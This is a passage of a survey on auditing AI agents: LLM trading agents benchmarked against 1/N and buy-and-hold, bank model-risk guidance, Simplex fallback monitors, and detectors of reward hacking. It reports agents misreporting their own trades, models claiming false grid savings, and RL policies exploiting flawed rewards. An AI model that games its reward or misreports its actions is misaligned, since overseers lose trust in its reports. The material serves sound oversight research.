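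MemTrial, the agent that Wu and colleagues built, measures the effect of each note by comparing decisions made on the same day:

1. The agent retrieves four notes and writes eight drafts of its portfolio, each with a different selection of them. Every note appears in four drafts.
2. When the outcome is known, MemTrial calculates what each draft would have scored. If the four drafts with a note average 1.8% and the four without it average 1.5%, the note contributed 0.3 points. A market rally lifts both averages, so it cancels out.
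3. Before each new decision, MemTrial uses earlier results to predict the contributions of the four notes. Afterwards, it calculates the correlation between its predictions and the measured contributions.
4. Once it has at least ten of these correlations, it tests whether their average is above zero.

The test statistic is

t = average correlation / (standard deviation / √number of correlations)

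Ten correlations with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.50 give a t-statistic of 1.90, just above the 1.83 needed for significance at the 5% level. An average of 0.25 would give 1.58, which isn't enough. If the test passes, MemTrial uses the draft whose notes have the highest predicted contribution, provided the prediction is positive. Otherwise it mixes the 1/N portfolio with the average draft, starting with 90% in 1/N and adjusting the mix as results come in.

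Wu and colleagues checked the test in an artificial setting where they planted notes of known quality. Drafts passed the test in 2% to 3% of decisions when the notes were useless and in up to 85% when the notes had a strong effect. On PortBench and the four-stock data, drafts passed in at most 0.6% of decisions. In the experiment with five asset classes, they passed in about 15%, but the drafts that passed did no better than the cautious mix they replaced.

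MemTrial finished at most 2.2% below 1/N on PortBench and the four-stock data because it stayed close to that reference. The best of the other learning agents finished 15% to 38% below 1/N. The notes contributed little to this difference, since the other agents came within 1% of MemTrial when Wu and colleagues made them stay equally close to 1/N. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a gain from such memory in real markets.

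### Trading contests

In a live test, a model can't have read about the outcome during training. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios of 15 US stocks for 50 trading days from August 2025. Every model made money, returning between 1.78% and 6.25%, but the results table has no passive reference, so a reader can't tell whether 6.25% was good for that period. The same models also bet on events through the prediction market Polymarket, where 17 of the 21 lost money, including GPT-4.1, which did best on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket.

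Yu and colleagues also replayed each portfolio with a delay to test whether the agents' latest decisions were better than older ones. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%. On stocks, two-day-old positions did very slightly better than fresh ones, so the agents' daily changes seem to have added little. An auditor can run this test on any trading agent without a model of the market.

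Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, did include buy and hold. They paired four agent designs with five language models and had all 20 combinations trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best combination | Combinations that beat buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.88% | 40.83% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.89% | 23.70% | 16 of 20 |
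| Bitcoin | 0.66% | 5.02% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | 18.56% | 39.66% | 5 of 20 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that agents can consistently outperform buy and hold, but most combinations of agent design and model did so only on BioMarin, whose stock fell. An agent can beat buy and hold on a falling stock just by owning less of it. All five successes on ether came from one design, whose returns were identical to two decimal places with every model, so they amount to one success. On Tesla, one combination did have a better Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility) than buy and hold, at 6.47 compared with 6.00.

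#### An account that beat the index without its language models

The most impressive return came from a paper account, which trades simulated money at real prices. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 14.4%. The account was also much riskier, falling as far as 26.8% below its earlier peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund. Its Sharpe ratio was lower too (1.46 compared with 2.10).

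In the system's design, one language model rates news about companies, another rates the state of the economy, and a fixed program turns their ratings into a portfolio. When a model's reply is missing or unreadable, the program uses a simple substitute for that model. The account ran on these substitutes throughout the recorded period, so no language model directed its trades. The 34.5% came from a rule that buys the ten stocks with the strongest recent gains.

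Jia and colleagues tested the models' contribution separately by replaying nearly the same months.

| Replay | Return |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 56.4% |
| Models adjust the stock weights and cash | 55.5% |
| Models adjust the weights, and one also sets the cash share | 58.7% |
| Rules only, always 5% in cash | 59.0% |
| Rules only, never any cash | 61.3% |

The model that set the cash share recommended buying gradually on nearly every date, which the program translated into 5% in cash. Always holding 5% in cash gave almost the same return without using a model. The market was rising, so portfolios with less cash earned more. None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. The replays are also a poor guide to what the system would earn, because they returned about 26 points more than the real account over the same dates, partly because the account had made no trades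 for 17 sessions.

#### Later results

In Liu, Lai and colleagues' *AStockArena* (2026), 13 models traded ten Chinese stocks for 82 trading days. Their returns ranged from −3.6% to 10.8%, while holding equal amounts of the ten stocks returned 1.7%. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days and a later group that used mostly simulated money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices, and the later group lost money.

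Newer models don't seem to have changed this. In Qian, Jiang and colleagues' *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, designed trading strategies using Chinese market data from 2022 and 2023. The researchers then tested one strategy from each model on data from 2024, and none beat the equal-weight market. The models may even have had an advantage, since their training data could have included information about 2024.

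### Separating skill from exposure

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate what agents chose from what the market gave them. Six models, mostly small and mid-sized, traded 56 large US stocks through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Wang split each daily return above the interest on cash into

α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise

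The β terms measure how much the portfolio moved with the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. An investor can get these returns cheaply by following simple rules. α is the remaining return, which could reflect skill at picking stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant α, and the β terms explained 78% of the return in the median run. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

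Wang also compared each decision with the same decision for a random stock in the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

Wang's work also shows how an auditor can get the reference wrong when testing on old prices:

- A rule that trades on company news earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% when each trade had to wait for the headline's publication and the next market opening. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the first version traded on news that nobody had yet read.
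- An equal-weight portfolio of the 56 stocks gained 40.1% in 2020, while the S&P 500 fund gained 17.2%. The list contains companies that are large now, which an investor in 2020 couldn't have known.
- GPT-5.6 Luna, given no data, named the direction of individual stocks' moves in 2022 correctly 75% of the time. Always naming the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. An agent tested on years before its training data end may therefore be remembering prices.

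### How long it takes returns to show skill

The information ratio is an agent's average yearly lead over its reference, divided by the standard deviation of that lead. An agent that leads by 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4, has a ratio of 0.5, which would be a respectable result for a professional investor. If the lead varies independently from year to year, the expected t-statistic is

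t = information ratio × √years

A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reaching it with a ratio of 0.5 takes (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years. Even then, only about half the agents with this much skill would pass, because the rest would have had worse luck than average.

A contest like LiveTradeBench lasts 50 trading days, or about a fifth of a year, so this agent's expected t-statistic would be 0.22. The agent would finish behind its reference in about 41% of such contests. For an expected t-statistic of 2, it would need a ratio of about 4.5, which means a lead of 18 points a year with the same variability.

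A contest's winner is even harder to judge, because the best of 21 agents with no skill and independent results would still have a t-statistic of about 1.9 on average. Randomness in a model's output adds to the problem. When Wang ran a model twice and changed only the random seed, the two returns typically differed by 5.2 points, while the gap between the best and worst models of the 2026 period was only 8.7 points.

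An auditor needs less time if the comparison is closer. If comparing each stock with others in its sector halves the variability of the lead without changing its average, the information ratio doubles to 1 and the time required falls from 16 years to 4. MemTrial uses the same principle, since all eight of its drafts face the same market. But most companies don't keep the same model for 4 years, so returns alone will rarely show whether a particular departure reflected insight.

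### What an auditor can check sooner

Trading costs are much easier to measure than skill because they depend little on whether the market rises or falls. In the four-stock test, the agent without memory paid about 0.02% a day more than the reference, or around 5% a year. A few weeks of records would be enough to detect this difference. The auditor can then ask whether there is a good reason to expect the agent's choices to earn an extra 5% a year before costs. The auditor can also spot the problem before the costs are charged by measuring turnover, the share of the portfolio that the agent trades in a period.

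A program can check every day, without any statistics, whether the agent has broken a risk limit by holding too much of one stock or too little cash. But the limits have to cover the risks that matter. The paper account capped each stock at 25% of the portfolio but had no limit for a whole sector, so its ten stocks could all fall together.

Agents also seem to follow simple risk instructions reliably. Wang told an agent to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. In all six pairs of runs, the agent held a smaller share in stocks with this instruction than without it, by 30 percentage points on average. An auditor can confirm such an effect in a few simulated runs, long before knowing whether the instruction was profitable.

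#### Checking reports and reasons

An agent's report of its own trades can be wrong, and the trading records show this immediately. For AStockArena, Liu and colleagues compared each agent's report with its orders and the changes in its account. They also checked whether the sources it cited supported the trade, whether it had dealt with the important facts available at the time, and whether it had stated its holdings and profits correctly.

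Agents had at least one problem at 73% of the 1,070 points where they traded. Most problems were in how they used evidence, such as citing a company's growing revenue while ignoring large losses reported in the same document. Qwen3 235B described its trades in a way that didn't match its trading account at 25% of the points where it traded. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.8%, but had problems at 68% of its trading points, which an auditor who looked only at returns would have missed. GPT-5.1 never traded, so its return was zero and it had no trades to audit.

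Liu and colleagues then recalculated the returns without the trades that had evidence problems, and the average return rose by 8.9 points. This might mean that poorly supported trades are bad trades, but 82 days in one market are too few to be confident. Checking reports is worthwhile either way, because nobody can supervise an agent that misreports what it bought.

An agent's reason for a trade can be well supported and still not help it make money. The agents in Wang's tests preferred stocks with good news, but a stock's news score had almost no correlation with its return over the next five days (0.004). When Wang removed the headlines or swapped in another company's, the two models tested earned just as much. An auditor who found that every headline was real and favourable would have learned that the agent was honest about its reasons, but not whether they were good reasons for the trade.

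### Benchmarks in bank supervision

Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for years, because banks rely on models whose errors may take a long time to appear. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, US supervisors asked banks to examine a model's theory and design, monitor it in use, and compare its output with actual outcomes. The monitoring included benchmarking, in which banks compared the model with an alternative and investigated discrepancies. Banks often call the alternative a challenger model and run it on the same cases as the model in use.

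SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers, and have enough authority to get it changed. A challenger model can give these people a specific disagreement to investigate, but it can't replace them.

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 replacement, keeps effective challenge, monitoring and comparison with outcomes. It suggests benchmarking for models whose theory is hard to examine directly. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

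SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. A mean-variance optimizer would therefore fall under the guidance, but an LLM agent that replaced it would not, because the guidance excludes agentic AI. It also excludes simple arithmetic, which probably rules out 1/N. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

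A bank could apply the older approach to a trading agent anyway. Since comparing returns with a reference could take 16 years, the bank would have to rely more on challengers and on quicker checks of costs, limits and reports. It could calculate the 1/N portfolio every day alongside the agent's and record the reason for each large difference before the outcome is known. Under SR 26-2, banks should also consider models that share data or assumptions, which is a good reason not to build the challenger on the same language model as the agent.

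## Simple controllers as fallbacks in physical systems

In vehicles, aircraft and factories, engineers let a simple algorithm, called a fallback controller, take over from a complex one before any damage occurs. They do this because a car heading for an obstacle may have only seconds left, whereas it can take years to tell whether a trading agent is skilled. They have also worked out how to prove that the fallback controller will take over in time.

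The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A simpler second controller uses control laws that the Boeing 747 had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second controller can handle.

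### How the monitor decides when to switch

A Simplex system consists of a complex controller, a simple controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the simple controller, starting there, would keep the system in recoverable states from then on. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s toward a wall 20 m away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything. If it needs 40 m to stop, the state isn't recoverable.

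The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover from that state.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The simple controller can always recover at step 4 because the monitor already checked the current state in the previous cycle. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the complex controller proposes, as long as the monitor's predictions are right.

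Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops. From 20 m/s, this takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 m before it starts to slow down. With v as the speed, the recoverable region is

distance to obstacle ≥ 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 5)

At 20 m/s, the monitor must switch no later than 50 m from the obstacle. The limit is 15 m at 10 m/s and 105 m at 30 m/s. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m between checks, so the monitor has to act slightly early. At 51 m, it must reject a command to hold the speed, because the car would be 49 m from the obstacle by the next check.

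*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this check. The designer can work out the recoverable region in advance, as with the formula for the car. When the region is too complicated for that, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and test whether it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

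The designer also has to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the car re-enters the recoverable region, it may drive straight back to the edge, and the car will alternate between braking and accelerating. Some systems therefore keep the fallback in control until the danger has passed or a person has examined the problem.

### Why the fallback can be a bad policy

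Simplex can use braking to a stop as its fallback, because the fallback only has to be safe. This policy would never get the car to its destination, and an auditor who scored the car's decisions against it would record a deviation almost all the time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes such a fallback controller as guaranteeing safety "potentially at the cost of performance".

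Inside the recoverable region, the monitor allows any departure from the fallback. The car can take a wrong turn, waste fuel or drive in circles without triggering a switch. But at the edge of the region, even a tiny departure can be unacceptable. A car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with its brakes already responding, stops just in time if it decelerates at 5 m/s². At 4.9 m/s², it hits the wall at nearly 3 m/s. The size of a departure is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

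The proof of safety also makes no assumptions about the complex controller. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the complex controller changes. This is valuable for LLM agents because their models change often, and the statistical guarantees described earlier weaken with each new policy.

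### Shields, barrier functions and aviation standards

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "run time assurance" for any mechanism that checks a controller's commands during operation and changes unsafe ones. Simplex is one such mechanism.

In reinforcement learning, researchers often call such a mechanism a shield. A program that learns to drive by trial and error would normally have to crash many times. A shield replaces the commands that would cause a crash, so the program can experiment safely during training. The program may then never learn to brake by itself, in which case the shield has to stay in place after training.

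A control barrier function lets the monitor intervene gradually. For the car, the function can be the spare distance, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. The designer might require that the spare distance never shrink by more than its current value per second. Ignoring the delay in the brakes, this gives

braking ≥ 5 × (1 − spare distance / speed)

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the car has 20 m to spare, so it can hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 m, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it has to brake fully. At each moment, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the complex controller proposed. The ride is smoother than with a sudden switch, but the calculation is harder because it requires a model of how each command changes the spare distance.

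Fighter aircraft already use run time assurance to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compares the predicted path of this manoeuvre with a terrain map and takes over when the path would come too close to the ground.

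According to Hobbs and colleagues, ASTM's standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, is based on the Simplex architecture. A later version also allows other kinds of filter. The standard covers aircraft with several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground and another to stay out of no-fly zones. These can conflict, since climbing away from a hill may take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would.

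### LLM agents compared with industrial controllers

Most LLM agents that control equipment are still experimental, and researchers usually test them in simulation. When they compare an agent with a classical controller, the controller is the reference for performance, so it has to control the equipment both well and safely.

#### Heaters and radio networks

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers as the most widely adopted controllers in industry. If e is the difference between the target and the measured value, a PID controller sets

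output = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The three K values are settings that an engineer tunes for the equipment.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 and other models try to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, the average error was 0.76 degrees with PID and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. In a simulation of the same heaters, it was 0.21 with PID and 0.62 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's error in simulation was almost three times PID's, although the researchers call the performance similar.

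The models are old, but the experiment also showed that delay is a problem. GPT-3.5 took an average of 34 seconds, and up to 73, to choose a setting for the real heaters. The heaters kept running during that time, so the temperatures no longer matched the ones the choice was based on. For the simulation, the researchers paused the heaters for 30 seconds at each decision.

In a mobile network, a scheduler must divide radio capacity among users in less than a millisecond. *Symbiotic Agents* (2025) found that LLMs took 100 to 1,000 milliseconds and lagged behind a proportional controller, which uses only the first term of the PID formula. In the resulting design, the proportional controller makes every decision and the LLM occasionally adjusts the controller's gain, K₁.

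#### Buildings

Buildings respond slowly to heating and cooling, which gives a language model more time to decide. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a simulated four-zone building over five summer days in Tokyo. Every five minutes, GPT-5 set the dampers, the fan and the cooling valve. The reference controller combined control loops like PID with rules adapted from Guideline 36, an industry standard for energy-efficient control.

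| | Rules | Trained controller | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (kWh) | 417 | 399 | 388 |
| Outdoor air (kg) | 69,378 | 73,472 | 63,963 |
| Time with CO₂ at or below 1,000 ppm | 97.3% | 100.0% | 94.9% |
| Highest CO₂ (ppm) | 1,083 | 1,007 | 1,033 |

The GPT-5 column gives the first of three runs, which used 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity than the rules. Part of the saving may reflect a different objective. The rules were set to a CO₂ target of 950 ppm, while the prompt gave GPT-5 a target of 1,000 ppm and an upper limit of 1,050 ppm. GPT-5 also brought in less outdoor air, so the building had less of it to cool. The trained controller, which was trained on 10,000 simulated days, saved 4.5% while bringing in more outdoor air than the rules did. Comparing GPT-5 only with the rules would not have shown that the building could save electricity without reducing its intake of outdoor air.

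A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, used 5.6% more electricity than the rules and kept CO₂ within the limit only 88% of the time. A company that replaced GPT-5 with a cheaper model could therefore get a worse controller than the rules it started with.

*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM agent with reference controllers in a simulated five-zone office, during a January week and a June week in each of three US locations. One reference used model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the results of many possible action sequences and carries out the first step of the best one. The others included a fixed temperature schedule and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The agent ranked first in all six weeks when energy and comfort had equal weight.

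However, the references may not have been well tuned. In Chicago in January, the fixed schedule left occupants outside the comfort range 62% of the time, compared with 5% for the agent. The predictive controller ranked below the fixed schedule in two of the six weeks. In June, the fixed schedule was slightly more comfortable than the agent in all three locations, although it used more energy. As in the inventory experiments, beating an untuned rule is weak evidence of how the agent would compare with a good one.

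Bhatt and colleagues' agent made a decision every 15 minutes and took about 4 seconds to respond. A simple rule took over when the agent's answer was unreadable or outside the permitted temperatures, which happened in 0.07% of decisions, or about once every two weeks. Unlike a Simplex monitor, this check doesn't predict what the building will do. It would accept a command to let an occupied office cool to 12°C in winter, since that is the lowest permitted heating setting.

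#### Power grids

Grid operators use optimal power flow to find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand within the laws of physics and the grid's operating limits. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) gives an example in which an LLM got a grid's losses wrong when answering from memory but right when using a solver.

In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four models to lower generation costs on a simulated 200-node grid by adjusting the generators' output. The grid was already running at close to the lowest possible cost, $27,564. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly found no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 37% and 35% because they changed which generators were running. The grid had a lot of spare generating capacity running, which helps cover a sudden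 failure. An auditor who knew that the starting point was nearly optimal would have immediately suspected that these two models had solved a different problem.

The models also had to find the most dangerous power line failures. All four identified the failure that would raise costs most, by 21.6%. But two other failures would leave no workable way to run the grid, which could mean a blackout. Claude missed both, and the other three models each missed one. A program can test every line in turn, and Konjicija and Peleš suggest a broader search of this kind.

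#### Where a slow model can be in control

| System | Time available for a decision | LLM's response time |
|---|---|---|
| Radio scheduler | under 1 millisecond | 100–1,000 milliseconds |
| Laboratory heaters | 30 seconds in simulation | 12 seconds in simulation, 34 on real heaters |
| Office temperatures | 15 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Grid planning | no fixed limit | 20–30 seconds |

At 20 m/s, a car travels 80 m in 4 seconds, so it could cover the whole 50 m before a model as slow as the one in the office replied. Such a model could still choose the route or the speed while a faster controller handled the brakes. Shioda and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a similar division for buildings, in which an independent supervisor checks each command and switches to a proven controller if a reply is late or a sensor fails.

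### The cost of switching early

A cautious monitor wastes some of the complex controller's ability. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 m/s² and need about 77 m instead of 50 m. If the designer always assumes a wet road, the fallback takes control about 27 m too early on a dry one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty, since Simplex's success depends on switching safely without giving up too much performance.

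Unnecessary switching can also make a system less safe if people respond by turning it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation of Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and concluded from these flights that pilots would accept the system if it activated less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This gave the developers a measurable limit on how cautious the system could be.

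A better fallback also lets the system switch to it later. A car that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake can wait longer, but engineers may be unable to prove in advance that its steering is always safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The fallback has to supply a complete plan for reaching safety, and the monitor checks the plan before it accepts the next command. If the fallback fails to find a new plan, the system follows the last one that passed. Because the monitor checks each plan, the fallback can be a neural network or a predictive controller. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s, and the aircraft never collided even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

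### When the physical model is wrong

The proof for the car assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a car that switches at 50 m hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. The usual remedy is to prove safety for a range of conditions, such as any braking between 3 and 5 m/s², which again means switching earlier. A sensor that detects rain could let the monitor use the longer distance only when necessary.

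The systems that the monitor depends on can fail too. If a faulty navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could steer it into the ground, so Auto GCAS doesn't activate when it detects such a fault. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee also requires the monitor and the fallback to run correctly in every cycle. If the operating system crashes and stops them, the complex controller has no protection.

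Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software around it. This is harder to ensure with an LLM agent than with ordinary control software, because the agent may be able to edit files and run programs. The monitor should run on a separate computer, or at least under an account that the agent can't change.

### Tasks with no safe state to return to

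A car can stop to stay safe, but many other systems cannot. An aeroplane would fall, so its safe state is a circular path that it can repeat. In farming, doing nothing is often safe, but nobody can take fertiliser back out of the soil. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, had GPT-5.6 agents manage a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. A fixed program checked the amount of water or fertiliser before each application. The agents did about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and better when the researchers changed the weather, location and soil. A limit on each dose would not be enough by itself, because many permitted doses can add up to too much.

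Office tasks seem to fit the design even less well, since an agent can't unsend an email or recall a payment. For tasks with checkable answers, Sha describes a version that needs no recoverable state. A fast but unverified program sorts a list while a monitor prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any items. If the program finishes on time and the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. Checking an agent's plans with a validator and keeping a classical planner in reserve, as suggested earlier, follows the same pattern. It also helps to have agents work on copies, as in Konjicija and Peleš's experiment, where the agents changed only copies of the grid's data and a bad idea wasted only computing time.

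Money can have a recoverable region as well. Suppose a café has 5,000 in the bank and needs 2,000 for wages, and its fallback is to stop ordering. The state is recoverable if

balance − orders it can no longer cancel ≥ 2,000

If the café already has 1,800 in such orders, the agent can spend another 1,200. The monitor would block an order costing 1,500 however good the agent's reasons were, but it would allow an order for 6,000 napkins if they cost no more than 1,200. To catch that order, the café still needs to compare it with the number of napkins it normally uses.

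Some actions have no remedy, such as sending a customer's private details to a stranger. The company can delay outgoing emails by ten minutes so that a person or program can stop them, or it can require approval for any message containing private data.

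## Detecting unwanted behaviour by distance from a trusted policy

The monitors in the previous section block individual commands that could cause damage. They would miss a purchasing agent that never does anything dangerous but tries to please its suppliers instead of keeping costs down. Such an agent should decide differently from a trusted policy, so an auditor could try to detect the wrong goal by measuring the difference. But an agent with the right goal also differs from the trusted policy if it makes arithmetic mistakes or finds a better solution.

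### Policies trained on flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) turned this idea into a test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to train policies in four simulated environments, with nine rewards that differed from what the designer wanted. A policy is "reward hacking" when it earns more of the stated reward but does worse at the intended task.

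In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the policy controls some of them. The designer wants short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway, which were far more numerous, didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. In an epidemic simulation, the reward covered public health and the economy but not political cost. A larger network imposed strict rules while the public could still see few signs of infection.

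For four of the nine rewards, the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew, so tests on smaller networks gave little warning. An auditor likewise shouldn't assume that an agent will still behave well after a model upgrade.

Pan and colleagues then built a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which is a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and must identify which of the other policies are problematic. It runs each unknown policy and regularly compares the probabilities that that policy and the trusted one assign to each action in the same situation. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities are identical. The detector's score is either the average of these distances over the run or their range.

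The table shows how often a detector would give a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
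| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Anyone watching the simulation would notice the stopped cars in the third row, but the average distances detected them little better than guessing. The range worked better than the averages in that test and in the epidemic, but worse in the other three, so an auditor wouldn't have known in advance which detector to choose. The samples are also small. The bottleneck test had only three acceptable policies, so its 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly.

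Polynomaly doesn't separate wrong goals from bad decisions either. One of the researchers labelled the policies by how well they did at the intended task, so a clumsy policy could get the same label as one that exploited the reward. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition in its experiments, where a policy is reward hacking only if it beats the trusted policy on the stated reward and does worse on the true one. A clumsy policy would usually do worse on both. An auditor who suspects a particular wrong goal can make the same comparison. For example, if the purchasing agent pays more than the reference policy would and its suppliers are unusually satisfied, the agent is probably favouring them.

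### Actions and the states they lead to

Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why comparing actions can fail. They imagine a car on a coastal road beside a cliff, with a trusted policy that drives slowly and stays on the road. Suppose an agent copies this policy, except that each of its 1,000 steering decisions has a 0.1% chance of being a sharp turn towards the cliff. Its action probabilities are almost identical to the trusted policy's, but the chance that it goes over the edge is

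1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Averaged over many trips, the car spends about 37% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, where the trusted policy never goes, so comparing the states that the two policies reach shows a large difference.

The occupancy measure does this formally. It records the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, usually with less weight on later times. The distance between two policies is the sum of the differences between their shares. The agent spends 0.37 less of its time on the road and 0.37 more at the bottom of the cliff, so the distance is about 0.74. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

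|average reward of trusted policy − average reward of agent| ≤ distance

The inequality holds for every such reward, so the auditor doesn't need to know the true goal. A similar bound exists for action distances, but it is much weaker when later rewards matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, the limit on action distance has to be 100 times tighter for the same guarantee.

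The inequality implies that an agent that stays close to the trusted policy can't be much worse or much better than it. A large distance could mean either, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that the agent has done harm.

Action distance can also rank policies in the wrong order. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but when it stands at a sprinkler, it perceives all the tomatoes as watered and collects a high reward. The policy that goes to the sprinkler is closer to the trusted policy than the best watering policy is when measured by action distance, but farther from it when measured by state distance.

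The researchers tested both distances on policies in training. Two of the trusted policies imitated classical algorithms: a PID controller that doses insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes, and a standard formula for how people drive. The percentages have the same meaning as in Polynomaly.

| Simulation | Action distance | State distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 89% | 100% |
| Traffic | 98% | 100% |
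| Insulin | 79% | 99% |
| Epidemic | 82% | 94% |

State distance was better in all four. But the test included training runs with little or no restraint on exploiting the reward, which ended up far from the trusted policy. A slight change in an agent's goal would probably be harder to detect. Action distance also did much better on traffic here than in Polynomaly, although the reward had the same flaw. The result seems to depend heavily on the trusted policy and on which other policies are tested.

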